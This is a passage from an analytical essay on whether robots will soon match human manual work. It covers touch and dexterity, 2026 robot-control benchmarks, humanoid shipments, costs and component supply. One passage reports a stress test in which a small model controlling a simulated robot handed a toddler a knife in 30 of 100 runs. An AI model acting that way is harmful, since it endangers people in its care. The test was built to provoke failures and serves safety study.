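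The plan copies an approach that has worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which is to collect a huge number of examples and let a neural network find the pattern. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers began with data that people had long known how to record. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and speech recognition learned from sound that engineers had first split into frequency bands. Cameras preserve what the eye needs to understand a scene, and writing lets people store language and read it anywhere. But nobody has a comparable way to record what a mechanic's fingers feel and play it back to someone else. A video shows where her fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or whether the part was starting to slip.

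A lot of information about touch and force is missing. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others detect the skin stretching. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register length and force. Brooks points to two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with anaesthetic, and she takes four times as long because she fails several times to pick up a match and then fumbles to turn it the right way round.

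Brooks also thinks that the robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Developers usually train a robot to go straight from its current sensor readings to its next movement. People seem to follow a plan with several steps, using touch to adjust each one. Researchers don't yet know how a machine could learn both the plan and the adjustments. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that he was confident of both criticisms, at least for the next ten years, but less sure of a third, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

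In March 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". When he repeated the prediction in January 2026, he allowed that dexterity might still improve markedly. His older forecast, which he left unchanged in July, is that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. Even 2040 is much earlier than Lee's median, although the hands would still have to come into wide use after that.

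Brooks has unusual experience and a commercial interest. One company he founded sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories, and another has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why they should fund it when humanoids are about to take over. But some people who sell humanoids also have doubts. In Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025), Marc Theermann, the chief strategy officer of a robot maker, wonders whether humanoids in the home are "a thing in the foreseeable future".

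Impressive robot shows do little to answer these doubts. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes a martial-arts display that the Chinese company Unitree staged with humans and humanoids in February 2026. Lee thinks dancing is fairly easy for robots and picking something up without crushing it is much harder. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, warns in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people read more into a dance when the robot doing it looks human.

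### What robots can do without touch

Critics of Brooks have replied that robots can use other senses. Collier mentioned that driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of their cameras. A reader of Brooks's essay suggested infrared, ultrasound and motion sensors, among others, for robots that handle objects. Brooks answered that he had no objection to any of these and was criticising only training with ordinary colour cameras alone. The critics' reply therefore refutes the broad claim that robots need a humanlike sense of touch, but not Brooks's narrower claim about relying on cameras alone.

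Cameras can also do more than Brooks suggests. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American says that a robot with rubber on its fingers can infer force by watching the rubber and the object bend. When it spreads peanut butter, it judges the pressure by watching the knife flex and the bread squash. The roboticist had not expected this to work nearly so well. Brooks had cited a list of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, which his colleague Benjie Holson drew up as a challenge to humanoid makers. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had robots doing most of them with plain cameras and simple grippers. Holson then set harder tasks, which robots had not managed by July 2026.

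A robot can't rely on vision when its hand is out of sight. Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one, and says many factory workers do this sort of thing all the time. A robot needs some kind of sensor in its fingers for such tasks, and his complaint about missing data holds for them. Researchers at MIT have begun to collect better data with a robot hand fixed to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the resistance they meet, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact.

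The evidence from people with numb hands is more favourable to robots than Brooks allows. A manipulation researcher who otherwise agreed with his essay was struck by how quickly the woman with the match adapted. She had relied on touch all her life, yet within about 20 seconds found another way to do the task, and he expected her to become about as good as before with practice. His own group has built soft robot hands that hold and turn objects without sensors, because the material gives way in the right places. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her movements are very different from other people's and would not be good enough for factory work or nursing.

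How much this matters depends partly on speed. A machine that takes four times as long as a person but runs nearly around the clock can do about as much in a week as someone who works 40 hours. That pace would be acceptable for packing boxes, but not for catching a patient who starts to fall. When a reader raised the point about speed, Brooks replied that his argument was not about speed and that current methods would not learn the tasks at all. The peanut butter example and Holson's first list suggest that this claim is too strong.

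Brooks's argument also does not rule out machines that look nothing like people. He told the reader who mentioned Stenger that many people without arms live well but could not do factory jobs unless someone restructured the work, and that humanoid companies promise to make restructuring unnecessary. Binder expects factories to restructure. Brooks predicts that within 15 years many so-called humanoids will have wheels, a varying number of arms, and suction cups or two-fingered grippers. He also sees large markets for hands specialised for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts. Brooks and Binder therefore disagree less about factory work than it seems. They disagree more about old buildings and machinery, where a robot has to do the work without any restructuring.

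### Work on human bodies

Nursing and elder care are harder to redesign for robots, because the patient can't be changed to suit the machine. A carer supporting someone's weight has to feel when they start to lose balance and shift her grip. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that he had seen no solid demonstration of a robot doing even one of the basic tasks, such as helping a person in and out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet.

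Walking robots may also hurt the people they are meant to help. They keep their balance by making fast, powerful corrections with their legs, and if one falls anyway, the moving metal can seriously injure someone. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, and the energy in those movements by at least as much. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. An engineer familiar with Agility's robot replied that a version safe enough to work beside people in industry was about 24 months away, and Brooks told him not to expect it that soon. Putting the robot on wheels removes much of the danger. Brooks would like to see a specialised machine that can safely lift and move a frail person, so that a carer could give that person much more care than she could alone. Lee expects a similar division of labour in factories.

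Care could thus keep many people in physical work long after robots had taken over the factories. But AI systems don't need this care themselves, so a shortage of robot nurses would prolong the robot lag without prolonging AI's own dependence on human physical labor.

### Whether better AI would close the gap

Erdil gives a more general reason to expect manual skills to be hard to automate, based on how evolution shaped the brain. The human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain could hold about 100 terabytes, so genes can specify only the body, some instincts and a method of learning, not the skills themselves. Erdil expects that method to be best for abilities that are both very old and important for survival, such as seeing and grasping. Machines need more data to make up for their worse algorithms, and data on movement is scarce. He therefore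 expects mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation longer than programmers and researchers.

The argument predicts an order of progress but gives no dates, and it attributes the difficulty to algorithms and data rather than to motors and joints. If that is right, AI that is good at AI research might close much of the gap between AI and robotics. AI as Normal Technology warns against taking comfort from the slow progress of robotics so far. Computer vision also looked like a permanently hard problem until performance jumped in about 2012. Most of the ideas behind that jump dated from the 1980s, but suitable chips had not been available.

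A similar jump in robot control would not improve the robots' hardware. According to Inference Magazine, even a superintelligent AI with perfectly realistic simulations and the best possible learning algorithm could not get today's robots to do everything that people do, because their hardware would limit it. In Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg divides the obstacles into perception, control and physics. AGI would help most with control, and perhaps with interpreting sensor data, but it could not add a sensor that the robot doesn't have.

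## What robots can do now

In the autumn of 2026, several teams put much better software in charge of existing robots, which is close to the situation the two sides disagree about. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model so far for turning camera images and instructions into movement. The company tested it in Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot succeeded 96% of the time at picking loose metal brackets out of a bin and putting them into the right containers, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

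It worked autonomously. But *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that Google DeepMind has not published the number of trials, the time each one took or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters because a small sample leaves the success rate uncertain. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, while 960 successes in 1,000 would put it between 95% and 97%. The pace matters too, because a robot that moved a bracket every 20 seconds and got 4% of them wrong would make about seven mistakes an hour, and someone would have to correct any it didn't detect.

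Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, though only in simulation. The firm, which benchmarks AI models, had general-purpose language models control a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, against 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

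Success varied widely by task. Astra succeeded in all 40 of its attempts at fitting a part onto a cart, playing a melody on a toy piano, showing the right sum on an abacus and walking the robot to its goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Every other model also completed the walking task every time. All the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

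### How a robot controller works

Many humanoids run on two AI models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains, with a faster and simpler program underneath. The bracket task would go roughly like this:

1. A large planning model compares the camera images with its instructions and decides on the next step, such as taking a bracket from the left-hand bin. It passes the step on in ordinary words.
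2. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in those words and the latest images. It puts out a series of numbers that specify where the hand should go and how it should turn.
3. A fast controller works out the joint angles that will put the hand there and adjusts the motors many times a second. On a walking robot it also keeps the body balanced.
4. The planning model checks the new images. If the bracket has slipped back into the bin, it orders another attempt.

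The planning model is far too slow to move the joints itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests published by Anthropic, estimates that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models in the tests produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Delays matter less for an arm bolted to a table, because it can wait for the next command without falling over.

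VLAs learn mainly from recordings of teleoperated robots. The first VLA, Google's RT-2, appeared in 2023. Google's researchers took a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Newer models can adapt to an unfamiliar robot with far fewer demonstrations. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that adapting to a two-armed robot takes a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

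Robots can also learn from simulation and video. Google uses another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to turn real scenes into simulated practice and to analyse failed attempts. Video of people can be recorded without a robot. In one experiment, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University filmed a person doing a new task and gave the recording to GPT-6 Astra, which did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. This is a single success, but it suggests that a capable model may sometimes need only one example where a VLA needs hundreds.

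### General-purpose models at the controls

A robot may no longer need a separate model to turn a language model's plan into movements. In 2022 a language model could list the steps for cleaning up a spill, but other software had to produce the movements. In tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, language models that steered a simulated arm directly completed only 0 to 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. Models that supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) did far better, but usually slightly worse than the VLA alone.

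OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and it was surprisingly good at controlling robot arms directly. According to Williams, it was for a time the top-rated model on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, but it paused for seconds at a time between movements. One doctoral student told Williams that it was "not very useful" as it stood. Another doubted that such models would take over robotics, because they are too large to run on board a robot and react too slowly when something moves.

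In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. Two tests required the robot to pick out the right object. On the harder one, conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time, while Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it worked from the camera images, at a cost of about $5 an attempt. Even on the easier test, Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text. The arms were the same throughout, so the differences came from the software and how Toloka had connected it.

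Tasks that need a close fit were much harder. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes two tests of 20 trials each on real robot arms. Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. The block can be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl, while the puzzle piece needs almost exact placement. The piece also touches the edge of the slot before it drops in, so the arm has to move it gently until it lines up.

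The results were similar on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark on which general-purpose models competed with specialised ones in the autumn. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general models were much better at following instructions and understanding space. But all four lost to a specialised model at complicated handling such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, which showed that the robot was already capable of the lift.

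The same tests give some support to Brooks's complaint about robots that go straight from their current sensor readings to the next movement. The system put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

Progress has been very fast since September 2026. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, measures the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, puts that share at 17% in August 2025, 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026. Tasks that need precision showed no measurable progress in the first year but improved sharply in the next three months. Benchmarks normally keep their robots and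 tasks fixed, so better software must account for most of the gain.

The best language model still finishes only about one in ten of the most difficult tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs $12 in computing, so each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 when failed attempts are included. Playground calculates that within a year the model would finish nine in ten of these tasks if the pace since September held, and about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The lower figure seems the safer guide because the faster trend covers less than three months and depends heavily on two models released eight days apart.

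Playground's data also bear on Binder's claim that an AI system able to do every remote job could operate a robot. Among 21 language models, those that were better at coding were usually better at robot control too, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Binder would expect this, because these models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much better at robot control than their coding scores predict. Playground attributes this to specific training by their developers, though public results can't confirm this. If so, skill with robots comes partly from general ability and partly from targeted training, and the second part would come only if developers chose to do that training.

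### Unfamiliar places and long jobs

A robot that succeeds in a fixed laboratory set-up may still be of little use in an unfamiliar kitchen. The Mercedes test took place in a real factory, but with known parts and containers. Artificial Analysis changed the room each time, but only in simulation. Good evidence from real robots in unfamiliar places is harder to find.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT Astra a memory of where things were in a room and a small library of skills, including walking, picking things up and opening drawers. GPT Astra used these to control a real Unitree G1 in a kitchen the robot had not seen before. The robot gathered coffee bags on the counter and threw away cartons of milk and juice that had gone bad. When someone asked for medicine that was out of view, the robot found it using stored images. The system needed no training data from that kitchen,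 which shows that a robot can work in a new place without anyone recording demonstrations there first. These tasks are too few to show how often it would fail in other kitchens.

A model can also misread a place it doesn't know. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on six everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. In the simulation, a small model called Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would happen in a home. The models often failed because they did not understand their surroundings, and a better robot body would not have helped.

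Small failure rates compound over long jobs. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and a robot does each one correctly 96% of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the robot will finish only 44% of its repairs. If it detects every mistake and can retry each failed step once, it will finish about 97%. Success therefore depends heavily on whether the planning model detects mistakes and whether a second attempt is possible, as it is when the robot drops a bracket but not when it shears off a bolt.

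### Hands and touch

Robots now use anything from two-fingered grippers to hands with roughly as many independent movements as a human hand. Apollo 2 can use the SharpaWave, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. Google DeepMind published results for several hands in July 2026, when it released Gemini Robotics 2. The table below gives some of the success rates, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

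| Hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fingered gripper on a Franka Duo | Pick up and place various objects | 74% |
| Inspire hand on Apollo | Pick up from a shelf | 76% |
| Inspire hand on Apollo | Pick up from a table | 68% |
| Inspire hand on Apollo | Pick up from the floor | 46% |
| SharpaWave hand on Apollo | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| SharpaWave hand on Apollo | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
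| SharpaWave hand on Apollo | Use a ziplock bag | 40% |
| SharpaWave hand on Apollo | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| SharpaWave hand on Apollo | Use a dustpan | 32% |

The gripper did better than the SharpaWave on most of these figures, but its task was easier. The two light-bulb results are a fairer comparison because the hand is the same. Unscrewing a bulb only requires turning it until it comes loose, but to screw one in, the hand must first line up the thread, which people do largely by feel. A hand that can unscrew a bulb is presumably strong and mobile enough to turn it the other way, so the joints are probably not the main problem. The robot seems to lack either a good enough sense of touch or software that can use one.

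Gemini Robotics 2.5 has probably made some of these figures out of date. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes, and reported that its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models and that it worked 20% to 30% faster. Even if its success rate with ziplock bags had doubled, it would still fail on one attempt in five.

Robots do some of their most impressive handling without a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, yet they did most of the tasks on the first list in Benjie Holson's challenge, the Humanoid Olympic Games. Holson had expected that putting a key into a lock would require force sensing. After visiting the company, he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do by sight. These results are weaker evidence about household work in general, because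 each task took hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations, and an owner can't record that many for every odd job.

### A test with a human operator

These results support Cotra and Binder on an important point. Software, rather than hardware, was the obstacle to much of what robots could not do in the summer of 2026, because by November better software let the same kinds of machine do some of it. The results support Lee and Brooks less clearly. Robots still fail at puzzle pieces, ziplock bags and dishwashers, as both men would expect, but a failure under AI control does not show whether a better controller could have succeeded with the same hand.

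Having an expert human operate a robot could show whether its software, sensors or mechanical parts cause its failures on a particular task. For the arm that fitted the puzzle piece only twice in 20 attempts, someone with several weeks' practice operating it would try the same task, seeing only through the robot's cameras. If she fitted the piece 18 times, the arm would be good enough and the software would be at fault. If she nearly always failed, the testers could add a wrist camera or let her feel the forces on the gripper. If she then succeeded, the problem would probably be missing sensors. If she still failed, the motors or fingers would be the most likely cause.

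A success proves that the robot's body can do the task, at least at the operator's pace. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the operator's controls may be clumsy or delayed, and an AI system might react faster than she can. The robot hand that the MIT researchers fixed to a glove would remove some of this doubt. Twenty attempts would also be too few to detect anything but a large difference, since 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 70%.

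Robot developers already run half of this test whenever they record a teleoperated robot completing a task. Before Physical Intelligence's model could learn to insert a key, a person had to insert it hundreds of times using the same gripper, with no sense of force. So the robot's body was already adequate for the recorded tasks, and only the software was missing. This is stronger evidence for Cotra's view than any of the benchmark scores, but the selection of tasks is favourable because researchers mostly record light work that their robots can do.

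The test would be most useful on the jobs that Lee and Binder disagree about, in places nobody has prepared for a robot. An operator could try to replace a leaking pump seal in a cramped machine room, or plug in a connector behind a flange where no camera can see it. If experts could do most of these jobs with today's robots, even slowly, Lee could argue only from price and upkeep. If they could not, AGI would need better robots, however well it could control the existing ones. The same method could answer Cotra's question about whether $100 million would buy one excellent robot hand, since a skilled operator could test the hand before anyone had trained a model to use it.

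## How fast robots can be built and what they cost to keep running

Even if someone built a capable robot body, AI systems would still depend on people for physical work until such robots were plentiful, cost less than the workers they replaced, and spent more time working than waiting for repairs.

### Shipments, targets and prices

Manufacturers shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when they made about 16,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. Counts for those six months vary widely. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to GDN Online. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the figure above 22,000, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cites IDC's count of nearly 25,000. The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone had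 shipped more than 40,000, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Some counts may include robots that others exclude, such as two-armed robots on wheels.

By Counterpoint Research's count, shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports more than 16,000 for the third quarter alone. Lee said a rapid rise would prove him wrong, but this growth is poor evidence that factories want the robots, so he has little reason to change his mind yet. Over 60% of the robots in Counterpoint's count for the first half went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Only 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses, or about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, according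 to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

American companies have shipped few humanoids. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* lists Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics among the makers that shipped 150 to 500 each in 2025. Robotics and Automation News (2026) cites a higher estimate for Tesla of nearly 5% of the world total, which would be about 800 robots. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026.

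Announced targets are much larger than shipments. Agility says its factory will make 10,000 humanoids a year, but Epoch AI estimates its current output at 150 to 500. The Chinese maker UBTECH raised its 2026 target for one series of robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000 after delivering about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year.

The industrial arm business is bigger but growing more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 arms in 2025, bringing the number in service to 5 million. The federation, an industry association, expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7% a year, output takes ten years to double.

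Prices are already close to those in the optimistic forecasts. Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for around $13,500, as Binder notes. The $20,000 often mentioned for Tesla's full-size Optimus is only a reported goal. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO, also at $20,000. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 for each humanoid it shipped, or less if part of the revenue came from other products.

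Industrial arms cost about the same on average. *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), from the same federation, values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, and Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) puts the number installed in 2024 at 542,000. If both figures refer to the same year, the average is again about $31,000. So $30,000 is a realistic price for a robot body today, though no robot sold at that price can yet do a mechanic's job.

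### What an hour of robot work costs

The purchase price matters less than what the owner gets for it. A simple way to compare a robot with a worker is to calculate the cost of the work that a person would do in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ working hours + running cost per hour) ÷ speed relative to a person

Working hours are the total hours the robot works before it wears out. Running costs include electricity, repairs, computing and the wages of anyone who looks after the robot. The formula treats failed attempts as slower work. The table applies it to five imaginary robots that cost $30,000 each, using illustrative inputs.

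| Robot | Working hours | Running cost per hour | Speed | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable, cheap to run, as fast as a person | 20,000 | $1 | 1 | $2.50 |
| The same, at half speed | 20,000 | $1 | 0.5 | $5.00 |
| The same as the first, but costly to run | 20,000 | $10 | 1 | $11.50 |
| The same as the first, but short-lived | 2,000 | $1 | 1 | $16.00 |
| Short-lived, costly to run and slow | 2,000 | $10 | 0.5 | $50.00 |

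A robot with only one of these faults costs less than a worker at $30 an hour, but a robot with all three costs much more. Two faults can be enough to make the worker cheaper, since a short-lived robot that works at half speed costs $32 even if it is cheap to run. In a country where a mechanic costs $5 an hour, the short-lived robot would be too expensive even at full speed, so the robot lag could last longer there.

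The first row is close to what optimists assume. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd assumes a robot lasts for three years of non-stop work, or about 26,000 hours. He puts electricity at about three cents an hour and annual maintenance at a third of the purchase price, which adds $1.14 an hour for a $30,000 robot.

Todd allowed up to $10 an hour for computing at first, but the language model that Playground tested on difficult tasks cost the equivalent of $240 an hour. Todd expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, which would cut that cost to $10 in almost three years and to $1 in five. A small model that runs on the robot's own chips avoids most of this cost, so the bill depends on how often the robot has to use a large one.

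### Breakdowns, batteries and repair

Working life is the most doubtful input. Todd assumes three years, and Lee assumes in an example that an elbow motor fails after a week. Industrial arms give a better idea of what engineers can achieve. The number in service grew by 9% in 2025, or about 410,000, while factories installed more than 600,000, so roughly 190,000 must have left service. This is about 4% of the total, which suggests a working life of more than ten years. However, the federation's estimate of the number in service is partly based on an assumed working life, so the result is not an independent measurement.

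A humanoid is harder to keep running than a factory arm because it carries its own weight and power supply and has more parts that can fail. Suppose each joint works for 20,000 hours on average before it breaks. A robot with 29 joints, like the Unitree G1, would then have a broken joint about every 690 hours, or once a month if it worked around the clock. Epoch AI says the current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. Adding two such hands to the 29-joint robot, with actuators of the same quality as its joints, would mean a breakdown about every 155 hours, which is less than a week. Lee's robot could therefore fail so often without a bad elbow motor if it had 129 actuators of this quality.

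The cost of a weekly breakdown depends on the repair. If the owner had to send the robot away for two weeks each time, it would work only a third of the time, and she would need three robots to keep one at work. If a technician could replace the joint on site in an hour, she would lose less than 1% of the robot's time. At $350 per repair for the part and labour, this would add about $2.25 to the hourly running cost, which most owners could afford.

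In conversation with Cotra, Lee granted that an AI civilisation that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep repairing or replacing the machines. Millions of robots would need a repair industry. If 100 million robots each needed an hour's repair every week, the work would occupy 2.5 million people full time. Unless robots learned to repair one another, AI systems would depend on those people as much as on the robots.

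Battery limits affect how many robots an owner needs more than they affect the cost per hour of work. A robot that runs for two hours and then charges for two can fill a post only half the time, so the owner needs either two robots or spare batteries and a way to swap them. Charging hardly wears out the joints, so each robot lasts about as many working hours as it would without the breaks. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts for Optimus, an eight-hour shift uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours.

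### The six-week payback

Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. The estimate assumes that the robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, never stops and costs nothing to run, so it earns back its price in 1,000 hours. At 40 hours a week, that would take 25 weeks. The slow robot in the last row of the table would replace $15 worth of labour an hour and cost $10 an hour to run, so it would need 6,000 hours to earn back its price but would wear out after 2,000.

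The number of robots could take longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar start from a similar calculation, in which a $100,000 robot does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and is twice as productive as the average labourer. It pays for itself in five months. But they point out that the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years. To double the number of robots in months, investors would have to pay for new factories at once and build them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, then cut it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

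The payback calculation is better evidence of how much buyers would want robots than of how soon they could get them. Over 20,000 hours, the best robot in the table would save its owner $580,000 in wages after running costs. While robots were scarce, buyers could bid the price up to far more than a robot cost to build. The profits would attract a great deal of investment, but the high prices would keep robot labour nearly as expensive as human labour until supply caught up.

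### Gears, screws, magnets and hands

Epoch AI has calculated, for each part of a humanoid robot, how many robots the world could build a year if robot makers bought all of the current output of that part.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal gears | Turn a motor's speed into force at large joints | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | Do the same where space is tight, as in wrists | 1,000,000 |
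| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | Measure twisting force and joint angle | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn a motor's rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4,500,000 |

Gears are the tightest limit on humanoid production. A typical humanoid in the calculation uses six planetary gears, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. That is about ten times the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects for 2026, so gears do not yet hold production back. The real ceiling is lower than 500,000 because other machines need the same gears.

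Gear makers can expand fairly quickly. Gears must be accurate to micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms of a chip factory. Epoch AI expects output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans. If demand surged, it thinks output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. If most makers copied the Optimus hand, each robot might need three times as many gears, many of them so small that existing suppliers may lack the capacity to make them. Many of the first customers, such as warehouses, could manage with simple grippers, but robots that replaced mechanics would probably need the more complex hands, so they might remain scarce for longer.

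The supply of magnets for robots is a political risk. Most servo motors contain permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China produces the great majority of these magnets. In April 2025 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and Elon Musk said the rules were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot. Engineers can build motors without rare earths, but these are usually heavier for the same force, which is a serious drawback in an arm that has to lift its own motors.

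China also dominates assembly. Its companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Suppliers, assemblers and customers there are close together, so they can try out changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a Chinese company in a hurry can build a robot factory in six to nine months, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. A long trade dispute could therefore leave AI systems in other countries dependent on human workers well after robots had taken over the physical work in China.

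### Converting the car industry

Shulman suggested converting car factories to avoid the slow growth of a new industry. Car makers already produce metal, motors and electronics in enormous quantities, and judged by mass, their factories could make about a billion human-sized robots a year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in all. Todd calculates that if half of that capacity could go into 80-kilogram robots, the industry would make some 840 million a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take under five years, because car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years during the Second World War.

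He also expects prices to fall steeply. In many industries each doubling of production lowers costs by around 20%, so ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000. He thinks $2,000 is possible in the long run, since a humanoid uses about a tenth of the material in a car. He doubled his estimate to reach that figure, in case the parts for fine movement remain hard to make.

However, mass is a poor measure of what a factory can do. A reader of Todd's article objected that cars are simple to make and tolerate loose fits, while a robot needs dozens of precise joints that somebody has to calibrate together. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Epoch AI's figures support a milder version of this objection. They suggest that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, almost the same as the 0.1 cars a year from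 a car factory. By floor space, the plants that make 90 million cars could make only about 80 million humanoids. The robots-per-square-foot figure is very rough, since it is the target for Agility's factory reduced by 40%. A mature industry might fit far more production into the same space.

Making a billion humanoids a year would also require 2,000 times as many planetary gears as the world makes now. Even at the fastest rate that Epoch AI considers plausible, a 30-fold increase in three years, gear makers would need almost seven years to reach that output. The car industry could still speed up production a great deal, since it has trained workers, machine tools and buildings. But Todd's estimate of five years is too optimistic unless AI systems improve robot designs, or the way suppliers make parts, enough to remove the gear shortage.

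### How growth rates change the date

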